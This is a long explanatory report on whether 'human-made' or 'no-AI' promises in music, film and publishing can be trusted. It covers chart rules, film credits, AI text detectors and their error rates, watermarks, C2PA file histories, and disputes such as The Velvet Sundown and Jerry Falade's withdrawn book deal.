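A radio company can easily keep a promise not to use AI presenters, because it employs its presenters. It has much less control over the records it plays, which arrive finished from other companies. To keep a promise not to play AI-generated music, it has to trust the record companies or use software that detects such music.

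iHeart has a commercial reason to make the promise. Its creative chief, Rahul Sabnis, cites the company's own research, in which 90% of consumers wanted their media from a real human even though 70% already used AI themselves, according to Radio Ink's *iHeart CCO Crunches the Numbers Behind ‘Guaranteed Human’*. Stated preferences didn't predict spending in Abel and Johnson's experiment, so the 90% may not say much about what people will actually listen to.

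### The Velvet Sundown

In June 2025 a rock band called The Velvet Sundown began appearing in Spotify playlists. Its profile had a biography, four named members and photographs. Listeners grew suspicious because they could find no concerts, interviews or other trace of the four musicians, and because the photographs looked AI-generated. Deezer, another streaming service, flagged the songs with its AI detector.

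An account on X that appeared to belong to The Velvet Sundown angrily denied that the band used AI. The man behind the account then told *Rolling Stone* that the band had used Suno, a program that generates songs from prompts, before admitting that he had no connection with the band. In July the band's Spotify biography changed to describe it as a synthetic music project. By then it had reached a million monthly listeners, according to DW.

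In its biography, the band had implied that its musicians were human but had not promised that no AI was involved, and the most explicit denial came from an impostor. Any promise made on social media has this weakness, because readers may not know who is making it. A signed declaration to a distributor would at least have included the signer's name.

Exposure led to a more honest biography, and the songs stayed on Spotify. Being known as artificial doesn't have to ruin an act. DW also mentions Breaking Rust, an entirely AI-made act that topped Billboard's country song downloads chart in November 2025, and Xania Monet, a virtual singer with a reported $3 million record deal. Someone who invents a band for streaming and gets caught can relabel it or start another.

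### What the charts can take away

The companies that compile music charts have more power over a successful song, because they can remove it from the chart. In January 2026, the Swedish branch of IFPI, the record industry's international body, barred "Jag vet, du är inte min" by Jacub from the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The people behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had made it in a "human-driven creative process". The two sides could both have been right because, as Steve Canfield points out in Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), the song's makers were defending the writing, while IFPI objected to the recording.

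IFPI has since adopted common rules for music charts, which it announced on 30 July (IFPI, 2026). A chart must exclude a recording if there is reason to believe that it isn't "substantially human made", and any AI service used on the recording must be lawful and authorised. IFPI applied the rules to the charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and began working with national groups to extend them to more than 20 others.

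The requirement for authorised services concerns copyright more than human work. A singer could lose her chart place for adding a few seconds of strings generated by an unlicensed program, but keep it if the program was licensed. The record companies that IFPI represents are developing and licensing AI services of their own, so a place in the charts doesn't mean a record is free of AI.

Australia's rules show how a chart might apply these principles. *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that an AI-assisted remake of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", with generated vocals and drums, had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 and peaked at number two. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) then changed its rules, starting with the chart dated 31 August 2026. ARIA's definitions count a whole recording as AI-generated if its lead vocal is generated, so a record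 like the Madonna remake no longer qualifies for the chart.

ARIA finds out about AI use mainly by having whoever submits a release fill in a declaration. It answers the FAQ question about how it will identify AI recordings with "You tell us", according to Interspace Music's *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Finds 31% of Artists Deny AI Use*. ARIA follows up with the rights owner only if somebody raises a credible concern. A distributor submits the declaration for many independent musicians, and it can only repeat what the musician told it.

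ARIA's code of practice sets much stricter rules for sales figures than for declarations of AI use. ARIA tests the figures it receives for odd patterns, and counts four copies bought in one transaction as a single sale whenever it can. It won't accept figures from a shop that an artist, fan club or record company owns unless the shop can show that it operates independently or submits regular external audits. These rules guard against people with a stake in the chart, who may be tempted to lie about sales, yet ARIA relies on the same people to declare their AI use. This is probably because sales leave receipts that an auditor can inspect.

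The code does give ARIA some ways to respond to a false declaration. It can ask a record company to help check whether a song is eligible, and remove the song if the company refuses. It can also correct old charts, withdraw gold and platinum accreditations, and ask for a number-one award back, while artists can contest an exclusion with their own evidence (ARIA, 2026). These penalties are serious for a hit but have no effect on a song that never charts.

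### The part of a song nobody can hear

A singer who asks a chatbot for lyrics and then records them herself with a live band couldn't truthfully sign Humanable's affidavit. But her song would need no AI label under the labelling standard that record-industry groups announced on 10 July 2026, because the standard doesn't yet cover lyrics or composition. ASCAP and BMI, two American organisations that collect royalties for songwriters, would also accept the song, since they reject only works made entirely by AI.

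The Australian chart is harder to predict. McGuirk quotes ARIA as saying that humans must have written the song, but the labelling definitions that ARIA adopted mention only the lead vocal and the main instruments. The musician will declare the chatbot if she is strict with herself, but nobody will be able to detect it from the recording if she doesn't.

Canfield suspects that the industry left songwriting out because a generated performance leaves traces in the sound, while a generated verse doesn't. It was technically possible to ask about songwriting, since Apple Music had already introduced a tag for AI-generated composition in March. But such a tag relies on songwriters to be honest, so it does little to catch those who lie.

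The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, has the same difficulty. We Rave You's *Recording Academy addresses AI concerns in its new guidelines* (2026) reports that the Academy decides eligibility largely from what entrants disclose and had announced no independent way to verify those disclosures.

Cynthia Zhu, who co-founded the music company HeartMuLa, proposes adding a declaration of AI use to the contract that musicians already accept when they upload a song through a distributor. In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), she argues that a false answer would then be a breach of contract, and the distributor could close the account. She also wants separate questions about separate uses, so that an AI mastering tool, which adjusts the final sound, isn't confused with an AI singer. Her plan makes lying riskier for a musician with a catalogue to lose, but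 it does little to deter somebody who can open a new account the next day. It also wouldn't detect lyrics written by a chatbot.

### Why a film is harder to vouch for

Film-makers usually write their own promises. *Heretic* denied the use of generative AI in its closing credits, and the credits of the television series *Pluribus* (2025) include the looser line "This show was made by humans". Leiden Law Blog compares such disclaimers to the protected names on French wines, which also add prestige. But a French winemaker has to satisfy an outside body before using a protected name, whereas a producer can add a disclaimer without outside approval.

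Tidy reports in *Is this product 'human-made'?* that the Mise en scène Company, a film distributor, put a "No AI was used" stamp on the poster for one of its films. The company has also published its own classification, which it hopes others in the industry will adopt. Its chief executive, Paul Yates, supports the AI industry, but he believes that human-made work now earns a premium and wants to "lean into that".

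Yates's company picked a good film to start with, because one person largely wrote, directed and edited it. A big production may use hundreds of freelancers and outside companies for effects, sound, titles, music and dubbing. Suppose 200 of them work on a film, and each has a 1% chance of having used generative AI without telling the producer. The chance that none of them did is about 13%, compared with 99% for a film made by one such person. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that suppliers are independent, when in fact many use the same software. Still, a producer who trusts each supplier can have good reason to doubt the no-AI credit for the whole film.

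Editing software adds to the problem. Adobe's Premiere Pro, a standard editing program, now has a feature that generates extra frames when a shot is slightly too short. An editor who uses it to hold a close-up for another half second may think of this as trimming. But that edit would make the no-AI statement in the *Heretic* credits false, and an audience would be very unlikely to notice.

Union contracts create some of the records that a producer would need to back up a no-AI promise. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, a studio had to tell writers if material it gave them was AI-generated, and writers needed the studio's consent to use AI themselves. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules that year requiring consent for digital replicas of its members. These terms protect workers but guarantee nothing to audiences. A studio could follow all of them and still use AI-generated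 paintings in the background of a scene.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences allowed generative AI in the rules it announced in April 2025 for the following year's Oscars, and it did not require producers to make any promise about using it. Under the rules, generative tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination, and voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work.

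### *The Brutalist*

The Academy wrote those rules shortly after an argument about the film *The Brutalist*. In January 2025 its editor, Dávid Jancsó, told the trade site RedShark News that the production had used software from Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, to correct some vowels in Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones's Hungarian dialogue. Jancsó, a native speaker, had also fed his own voice into the software. He said generative AI had also helped with architectural images near the end of the film.

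The director, Brady Corbet, responded that the performances were the actors' own and that the software had only refined some Hungarian pronunciation. He denied that the design team had used AI to create buildings and said that artists had drawn the images by hand. He explained that the editing team had made pictures for a video in the background of one shot to look like poor computer graphics from around 1980.

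No one had promised that *The Brutalist* was free of AI, so this wasn't a breach. The film went on to win three Oscars, including Best Actor for Brody. But a breach would probably come to light the same way, through someone who worked on the film. Few viewers outside Hungary could have judged those vowels, and a good correction would have fooled most Hungarians too. The information came from a technician who was talking about his work and apparently saw nothing shameful in it. If the credits had contained a promise like the one in *Heretic*, he would have had a good reason to keep quiet.

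The editor and the director also described the same images differently. If conflicting accounts from two people that senior can leave outsiders unsure about one sequence, a distributor who buys a finished film is unlikely to be able to check all of it.

### Who signs, who knows and who pays

| Promise | Who makes it | Who could know if it is true | Main cost of a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanable certificate | Artist or owner of the rights | People who wrote and recorded the song | Perjury, at least in principle |
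| Upload to Bandcamp | Musician or record label | People who wrote and recorded the song | Removal of the music |
| Declaration to ARIA | Whoever submits the release | People who wrote and recorded the song | Chart place, accreditations, awards |
| "Guaranteed Human" | iHeart | iHeart for presenters, record makers for songs | Embarrassment |
| Film credit or poster stamp | Producer or distributor | Each supplier, for its own part | Bad publicity |

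The person who signs a no-AI promise for a song was often present when the song was made, so a false promise is more likely to be a deliberate lie and a heavy penalty is more reasonable. For a film, the signer is mostly passing on what other people said, so a heavy penalty for any false credit would mainly discourage careful producers from making the promise.

Bands and film companies also have different financial incentives to keep a no-AI promise. A band with a career ahead of it has a reputation to protect. Film producers often set up a separate company for each film, and that company may have little left to lose once the film has been sold, much like the one-off seller for whom reputation was worth nothing. The director, the studio and the distributor will still want to make other films, so a promise with one of their names on it is easier to believe than an unsigned line in the credits.

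A producer could make a no-AI credit more credible by asking each supplier, before paying its final invoice, to sign a statement that its work used no generative AI. The credit could then be limited to what those statements cover, such as the script, the performances and the finished images. Suppliers might still lie to get paid, but an effects company that hopes for more work from the same studio would risk future contracts by lying about one shot. If someone later said in an interview that AI had been used, the producer would know which supplier to ask.

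## Can tests of the finished work find hidden AI use?

A certifier can test the book, song or picture itself instead of relying on signatures. Testing needs no cooperation from the maker and can happen years after publication. Verify My Writing already grants its seal based on a detector's score, and some publishers run manuscripts through Pangram before buying them. The best text detectors now rarely flag work written entirely by people, but they still miss a good deal of AI use, and some kinds leave nothing in the text to detect.

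### How a detector learns, and what its score means

Chatbots tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Free tools such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars use a language model to measure how likely each word in a text was, given the words before it, and flag text that is unusually predictable. The makers of commercial tools such as Pangram and GPTZero instead collect human writing, have AI models write counterparts to it, and train a classifier to tell the two apart.

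Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built small detectors of this second type. They took 4,000 abstracts of scientific papers from 2009 to 2018 and had 23 AI models rewrite them. They trained each detector on about 3,200 originals and as many rewrites, then set its cut-off score so that it flagged 1% of about 31,000 other human abstracts. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer human abstracts but missed more AI text, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without its false-positive rate.

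The scores are easy to misread. Pangram 3.1 splits a text into passages called windows and gives each one a score from 0 to 1 and a label, ranging from "Human-Written" through two grades of AI assistance to "AI-Generated" (Pangram, 2026). According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the score in version 4 is the estimated probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the estimated probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean a 100% estimated probability that the text is AI-assisted, or a 50% estimated probability that it is human-written and a 50% estimated probability that it is AI-generated.

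A score of 100% from an AI detector is not conclusive, and two cases in 2026 were settled by something other than the score. In August, Pangram gave that score to a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who replied "Of course I used AI", as Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues recount in *IdeaLens* (2026). Jamir Nazir's story "The Serpent in the Grove" had received the same score in May, but Nazir was cleared of misconduct and won the overall Commonwealth prize, according to Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026).

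### How often are text detectors right?

The most detailed test of partial AI use comes from computer science, where conferences worry about experts who let a chatbot write their peer reviews. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, started with 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before chatbots could have written them. They had AI models write new reviews of the same papers, expand key points from the human reviews, and polish the human reviews without changing their content. The full set had 50,156 reviews, including 2,000 texts that they also disguised. The table gives the share that each detector labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

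| Detector | AI wrote it from the paper | AI expanded a person's key points | A person wrote it, AI polished it | A person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The three free tools at the bottom miss too much to be useful here. The commercial ones catch nearly all text written entirely by AI, and later tests of Pangram also found hardly any false accusations. Nakajima and Mizuno ran it on 5,000 abstracts written by people and got one false flag. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports 2 flags among 20,100 web pages from a control period. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on texts from 24 public collections, including student essays, news and fiction.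 Pangram caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, did equally well, with one false flag.

All these figures share a weakness, because researchers can be sure that a text is human only if it is old, and a detector may have seen old texts in training. Nobody can measure false positives on this year's novels in the same way. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram flagged none of the study's abstracts from 2013 to 2015 but 15% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the newer abstracts were surely written with AI, but nobody knows how many.

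AI detectors vary widely in quality. The Authors Guild tested five of them on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71% AI-written, and ZeroGPT rated an obituary of Joan Didion 66% AI-written. Pangram gave all ten a score of zero. That result is encouraging, but a tool that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still have about a 35% chance of flagging none of the ten.

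### When AI only polished the text

The commercial tools disagree most on polished text. Pangram labelled 3% of polished reviews "AI" and 22% "Mixed", and passed the rest as human. GPTZero passed only about 10% as human. A certifier therefore has to decide how to treat "Mixed" labels before it runs any test. On college admissions essays, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "Mixed" labels and low-confidence results also counted as AI use.

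Detectors flagged polished text much more often in other experiments. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that a detector named MELD flagged 39.5% of polished reviews but only 0.1% of untouched human ones. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes newer detectors with the same problem. When Karr and colleagues had an AI model refine human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones. Their prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose, while Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Saha and colleagues noticed that models sometimes add new points when asked only to polish, especially if the user attaches the paper under review.

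Whether such a flag is a false accusation depends on what the author promised. The conferences allowed polishing, so a flag could damage the reputation of a reviewer who had followed the rules. The Authors Guild forbids AI from rewriting whole sentences in books that carry its mark, so a flag on a heavily polished manuscript may be correct. The Guild does allow word-level correction, which is closest to the Grammarly-style edits in the peer-review study, the only kind of AI assistance there that did not cause a notable rate of false flags. A strict promise is therefore easier to test fairly than a lenient one, though Pangram would still have missed three-quarters of the polished reviews.

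### New models and disguised text

A detector's catch rate also depends on which AI model the cheat used. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram 3.3.2 on rewrites by all 23 models in their study. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model whose vocabulary differs sharply from that of the company's earlier models. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors, when trained only on text from a company's earlier models, usually caught more than 85% of a new model's rewrites, but they caught only 27% of GPT-5's and 4% of Muse-Glimmer's.

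Training on every model didn't fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors and flagged anything that any of them caught, they found nearly all the AI text but also wrongly flagged 12% of the human authors. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged fewer than 1%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram also accepts missing more AI text in exchange for wrongly flagging fewer people. When it released version 3.3, Pangram admitted that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. It has since retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, and nobody can assume that the replacement has the same blind spots or that it has none.

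Cheats can also use a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI text to get it past detectors. The evidence on how well humanizers work is contradictory. When Karr and colleagues ran their AI rewrites through one called Undetectable AI, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of them. Saha and colleagues used the same product on AI-generated reviews, and Pangram still labelled 93% of them "AI" or "Mixed". Pangram claims that version 4 catches 98.8% of text from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents*. These tests used different texts and software versions, and the makers of detectors and humanizers keep updating their products.

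Books in languages other than English are harder to check. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 71% of one set of non-English AI texts. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4's successor says the tool isn't meant to judge AI translations. This kind of test is therefore poorly suited to a translated novel with a human-made label.

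### What is a flag worth?

Suppose a label covers 5,000 books, about as many as the American Human Authored scheme had in March 2026, and 5% of them break the rule. A detector with a 90% detection rate catches 225 of the 250 breaches. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 48 of the 4,750 honest authors. Of the 273 flags, 83% are right. In general, if *b* is the share of books in breach, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

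b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The answer changes a great deal with *b*, which the certifier doesn't know:

| Books in breach | False-positive rate | Breaches caught | Honest authors flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 225 | 48 | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 45 | 50 | 48% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 225 | 5 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 45 | 5 | 90% |

If only 1% of authors cheat, even a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of honest authors accuses more honest people than dishonest ones. Catching every cheat would raise the share of correct flags only from 48% to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 90%. At the false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, one in 5,000, the certifier would expect to accuse about one honest author in the whole register.

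A low false-positive rate doesn't help the buyer if the detector misses most breaches. If 5% of books are in breach and the detector catches 90% of them, only about 0.5% of the books that pass are in breach. If all the breaches involved a model like Muse-Glimmer and the detector caught only 20% of them, the figure would be about 4%, barely lower than the 5% rate before testing.

A detector has many chances to be wrong when it checks a whole book. An 80,000-word novel contains about 230 windows of 350 words. If each window independently had a one in 10,000 chance of a false flag, about 2% of human-written novels would have at least one flagged window. A certifier therefore needs to set a minimum share of flagged text for failing a book. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study that ran books through Pangram chapter by chapter, counts a book as having substantial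 AI text only if more than 25% of its windows are flagged. That threshold protects honest authors, but a novel with two generated chapters out of ten would pass. Saha and colleagues caution that errors may cluster within one author's work, since a style that causes one false flag may cause others throughout.

Cost is another problem. Pangram charges software customers five cents per 100 words, according to The Decoder, so checking one such novel would cost $40, four times the Guild's fee for non-members. Checking all 5,000 would cost $200,000. General-purpose models may lower the cost, since Desai and colleagues put the cost of using GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fourteenth of Pangram's.

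### A detector that was 98% accurate

Sellers of AI detectors often advertise a single accuracy figure, which doesn't show how often the detector flags human work or how often it misses AI use. On the 5,000 books with 1% in breach, a test that labeled every book "human" would be 99% accurate but would miss all 50 books in breach.

Some advertised accuracy figures are also wrong. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, announced a case against Workado, which sold an AI detector as 98% accurate. According to the commission's complaint, Workado claimed that the tool was trained on a wide range of writing, when it was trained only on academic text. In independent testing on general-purpose text, it was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. An order that the commission finalised that August bars Workado from advertising a detector's accuracy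 without reliable evidence.

The case punished an unsupported claim but didn't set a standard for detectors. People who run a label that relies on a detector should still ask its seller for the same evidence: how often the detector flags human work as AI and how often it misses AI work. Both rates should be measured on the kind of work the label covers, because a detector that is accurate on academic abstracts may not be accurate on romance novels.

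### Images, music and video

Detectors for pictures and sound look for traces that generative AI leaves, such as unusual textures or regular patterns in a recording's frequencies. They can be very accurate under good conditions. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha, Passananti and colleagues at the University of Chicago compared five automated detectors with several groups of people on human art and AI imitations. The best detector, Hive, was right about 98% of the time and never flagged human art as AI-generated. Artists experienced at spotting AI images also did well. They mistook human art for AI more often than Hive did, but were harder to fool with deliberate alterations.

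Music detectors have a similar weakness. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), researchers at Deezer trained a classifier that reached 99.8% accuracy in the laboratory, but simple changes such as shifting the pitch or re-encoding the file could make it misclassify tracks. For video, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media. The free video detectors' scores were about half what they had been on older academic tests. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

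These tests predate the current generators, so the exact numbers are already out of date. Most are also easier than the tests a certifier would need. An extra half second at the end of a shot, or an AI painting on the back wall of a set, is a tiny part of a film otherwise recorded with cameras. A detector that judges whole clips may well label such a film human-made, because nearly all of it is.

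### Why watermarks only help in one direction

A watermark is a signal that an AI company adds to its output on purpose, so checking for one doesn't require guessing from style, as a detector must. In one published design for text, the software uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two halves, then slightly favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key would pick about 100 out of 200 words from the favoured half. If 150 of the 200 words in a passage come from that half, the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in a billion. Pictures, sound and video can carry similar signals in details too small to notice.

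A watermark is therefore strong evidence that AI software handled the file, like the hidden phrases that the conference ICML planted in papers to catch chatbot-written reviews, but it doesn't show how much the software did. A photographer who uses a generative tool to remove a litter bin may end up with a marked file, even though nearly everything in the picture came from her camera.

Finding no watermark doesn't show that a work was made without AI, because some models don't add watermarks and cheats can often remove them. The maker of the work may also have turned off watermarking in a downloaded model, or the certifier may lack the key to detect it, since each AI company holds its own. Certifiers can use watermarks to catch careless cheats, but they can't certify a work as AI-free just because they found none.

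### What leaves no trace in the finished work?

A novelist who takes her plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence herself may now be detectable. IdeaLens, a detector built by Rajendhran and colleagues, reduces a text to an outline of its events or arguments and judges the outline instead of the wording. The team had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories from the outlines of AI-generated ones. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of these stories, and IdeaLens flagged 68%. Desai and colleagues put the same question to general-purpose models, and the results ranged from 30% for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Claude Fable 5.2.

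But these writers had the full outline of a 500-word story and mostly stuck to it. The stories IdeaLens missed tended to be ones whose writers had added events or details about an invented world. A novelist adds far more than that in two years of work, and if all she took from the chatbot was "a heist in a lighthouse", there may be nothing left to recognise. A flag on ideas would also be hard to act on, because many people invent plots that resemble others.

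Other uses leave no trace in the finished work. Once Sandfall had replaced the AI-generated posters in *Expedition 33*, even a perfect detector would not have flagged the game. Nor could it detect concept art that a team discarded, a chatbot's criticism of a draft, or research. Text that an author rewrites by hand from an AI draft is nearly as hard to detect, as Pangram's 8% suggests. Tests of the finished work can therefore support a promise about what is in it, such as the Guild's rule on text, but they can't establish a promise about how it was made, such as the credit on *Heretic*.

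### Should a label require a test?

The best argument for requiring a test is that it would at least stop authors who paste in raw chatbot output and are willing to sign a false statement that they didn't. It would also catch cases where an editor used AI without telling the author, before a reader notices. With false-positive rates near one in several thousand, false accusations seem likely to be rare.

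The Authors Guild considers no detector reliable enough yet, though its FAQ leaves open the option of buying detection software if that changes. It argues that skilled writers are especially at risk of being wrongly flagged, because AI models learned from polished prose and now produce text like it. The worry is reasonable, but the Guild's own trial doesn't support it for the better detectors. Three of the five scored the Guild's polished articles at or near zero for AI.

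The concern about fairness is harder to answer. An accused author can't examine how a detector reached its score, and the Authors Guild reports that some writers have already changed their style to avoid sounding like AI. According to Lynch's *The detection wars* (2026), Orna Ross, who directs the Alliance of Independent Authors, also stresses due process, which she thinks matters more than certifying work as human-made. Karr and colleagues, who want detector scores to count only as weak evidence, found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but 2% of those in chemistry. Theologians may use AI more, but if the gap partly reflects how they write, applying the same cut-off to every field would be unfair to them.

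Requiring two detectors to agree would protect some innocent authors but also let more cheats through. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, GPTZero agreed on 78%.

Another flaw of testing before publication is that authors know when the test is coming and can run the manuscript through the same detector first. Unannounced tests after publication would be harder to prepare for, because the printed text can't change and the certifier could use a detector that didn't exist when the author wrote the book. Testing a random tenth of the 5,000 books would cost about $20,000. At a 90% detection rate, each cheat would face a 9% chance of discovery. That is enough to keep the firm in the earlier example honest if the penalty is a million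 dollars, but well short of the 22% needed without a penalty.

Most authors could never pay such a penalty, and a certifier that withdrew certificates on a score alone would eventually withdraw one from an honest author. It would do better to use the score to decide whom to question, and to leave the certificate in place until the author has had a chance to show how the book was written.

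## Can records of the making process show that people made it?

An author whose work gets a bad score from an AI detector will usually offer her drafts to show that she wrote it. Drafts are one kind of *process record*, meaning evidence from the making of a work. A good record can show that somebody spent months on a book, a picture or a song, but it can't show everything that person consulted. AI can also now produce plausible fake drafts of a book.

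Records are still attractive because they could work as a costly signal. An honest maker produces most of them in the course of the work, while a cheat has to fake them. Their value therefore depends on how hard they still are to fake.

### What each kind of record is worth

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open | Cost to the maker | How easy it is to fake now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts and notes | The text changed over time | What made the changes, and whether the dates are real | Almost none | Easy: a chatbot can write rougher versions of a finished text, and anyone can reset a computer's clock |
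| Edit history from an online word processor | When each passage went in, and whether it arrived in one block | Whether the typist was copying | Almost none | Harder: the service sets the dates, but a cheat can retype AI text |
| Layered art file | Sketch, lines and colour as separate parts | Whether the artist traced or painted over an AI picture | Large files | Moderate: software can split a finished picture into layers |
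| Music session file | Each performance, note and setting | Who or what wrote the tune and the words | Large files, which may not open in later software | Moderate: some song generators export separate tracks |
| Keystroke or screen recording | Nearly everything done on one computer | A phone or second computer beside it | Privacy | Slow by hand, quicker with a program that imitates typing |
| Signed file history | Which device or program handled the file | Anything that happened outside those programs | Little, with software that supports it | Hard to alter afterwards, easy to start from an AI picture |

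A genuine record can mislead. Friedman argues that drafts prove little because writers can use AI throughout revision. A novelist might paste chapter three into a chatbot, ask for tighter prose, save the result as draft six and correct it by hand in draft seven. Her drafts would all be genuine and correctly dated, but the novel would contain AI text.

An agent or publisher could learn more by running a detector on every draft. If the flagged passages first appear in draft six, the agent or publisher can ask about the week when the author added them. If the passages are already in draft one, the ten later drafts are not evidence that the author wrote them.

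Just reading the drafts is a weaker check, because people are bad at recognising AI prose. SmarterArticles describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 rewrote passages by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers. The researchers gave 119 people pairs of excerpts and 90 seconds to pick the human one. The participants were right 297 times out of 595, no better than chance. An editor with a week to read a whole novel might do better, but a firm would be unwise to rely on that.

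Keystroke logs make cheating slower. Somebody who types 40 words a minute needs about 33 hours to copy an 80,000-word novel from another screen. That is tedious but much less work than writing one. Real writers stop, delete and jump back to earlier chapters, so straight copying looks odd in a log, and a careful cheat would have to fake those habits too.

In art and music, failed attempts are often the most persuasive part of a record of the making process. A guitarist's session file may hold thirty spoiled takes of a solo, which few cheats would think to generate. But the file doesn't show where the chords or lyrics came from. A digital painter can also paint over an AI image and then delete the layer containing it, leaving a file that looks like any other painter's.

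### How a signed file history works

C2PA is a standard for signed file histories, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Signals of Provenance* as an open specification that several makers of cameras and creative software are building into their products. Most people encounter it as Content Credentials.

Suppose an illustrator photographs her pencil drawing, then colours the image on a computer. Her camera records statements about the photograph, such as the time and the camera model. It also computes a *hash*, a long number derived from the image data that would change if anyone altered a single pixel. The camera puts the statements and the hash in a record called a *manifest*, signs the manifest with a secret key, and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

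When she opens the photograph in a painting program that supports C2PA, the program lists the photograph as an ingredient, records the kinds of edits she makes, computes a new hash, and signs a new manifest. A buyer's software can recompute the hash, compare it with the one in the manifest, and check the signature and the certificate. If somebody altered the picture or its manifest after the last signature, the check fails.

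A successful check therefore shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is free of AI. Adobe Firefly and OpenAI's DALL-E attach credentials to the images they generate, so a fully generated picture can pass the check. Its manifest would normally identify it as AI-generated, and TikTok uses such credentials to label AI content automatically. Like a watermark, a credential is much better evidence of AI use than of its absence.

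The illustrator's file would also pass if she had traced her pencil drawing from an AI picture on a tablet, because neither the camera nor the painting program would have recorded the tablet. A buyer also can't infer much from a missing history, since taking a screenshot is enough to lose it.

Signed histories make some kinds of cheating harder. If a trusted camera signed the original and every later program records generative edits, a cheat has to bring in AI material from outside, for instance by photographing a print of an AI-generated image. This helps a press photographer, whose promise is mostly about what happened to the photo after it was taken, but does little for a novelist who promises that the plot is entirely their own.

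Ide and colleagues cite VerITAS, an extension of the standard that could make checking less intrusive. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker verify one fact without learning anything else, to confirm that an image has had only permitted edits. A photographer might then not need to hand over the original.

Buyers may still misread the badge. Ide and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people often confuse a trustworthy history with trustworthy content. A shop that displayed a valid credential beside the words "human-made" would benefit from the same confusion, even if the history did not support the claim. Buyers will probably see more of these badges because regulators favor them. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) lists provenance rules as one focus of new regulation of online information since 2023.

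### What Jerry Falade offered

The costliest dispute over a process record so far concerns *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University. *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (Taiwo, 2026) reports that Macmillan's Minotaur won the book in a 14-way auction. The two-book deal is usually valued at $2.4 million, though Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) found reports ranging from $2 million to $4 million.

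About three weeks after the agents began sending the book out, an editor raised doubts about the prose, which had a peculiar rhythm and overly symmetrical comparisons. Niumata recounts in *The $2.5 Million Question* that the agents questioned Falade in detail and believed his denial. They said his account changed at a later meeting on 29 July 2026, and they withdrew the book that day.

The agents told publishers by email that they could no longer authenticate "how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". They had trusted his assurance that he hadn't used AI to write or edit the book, and although they could no longer substantiate it, they didn't accuse him of anything in the email.

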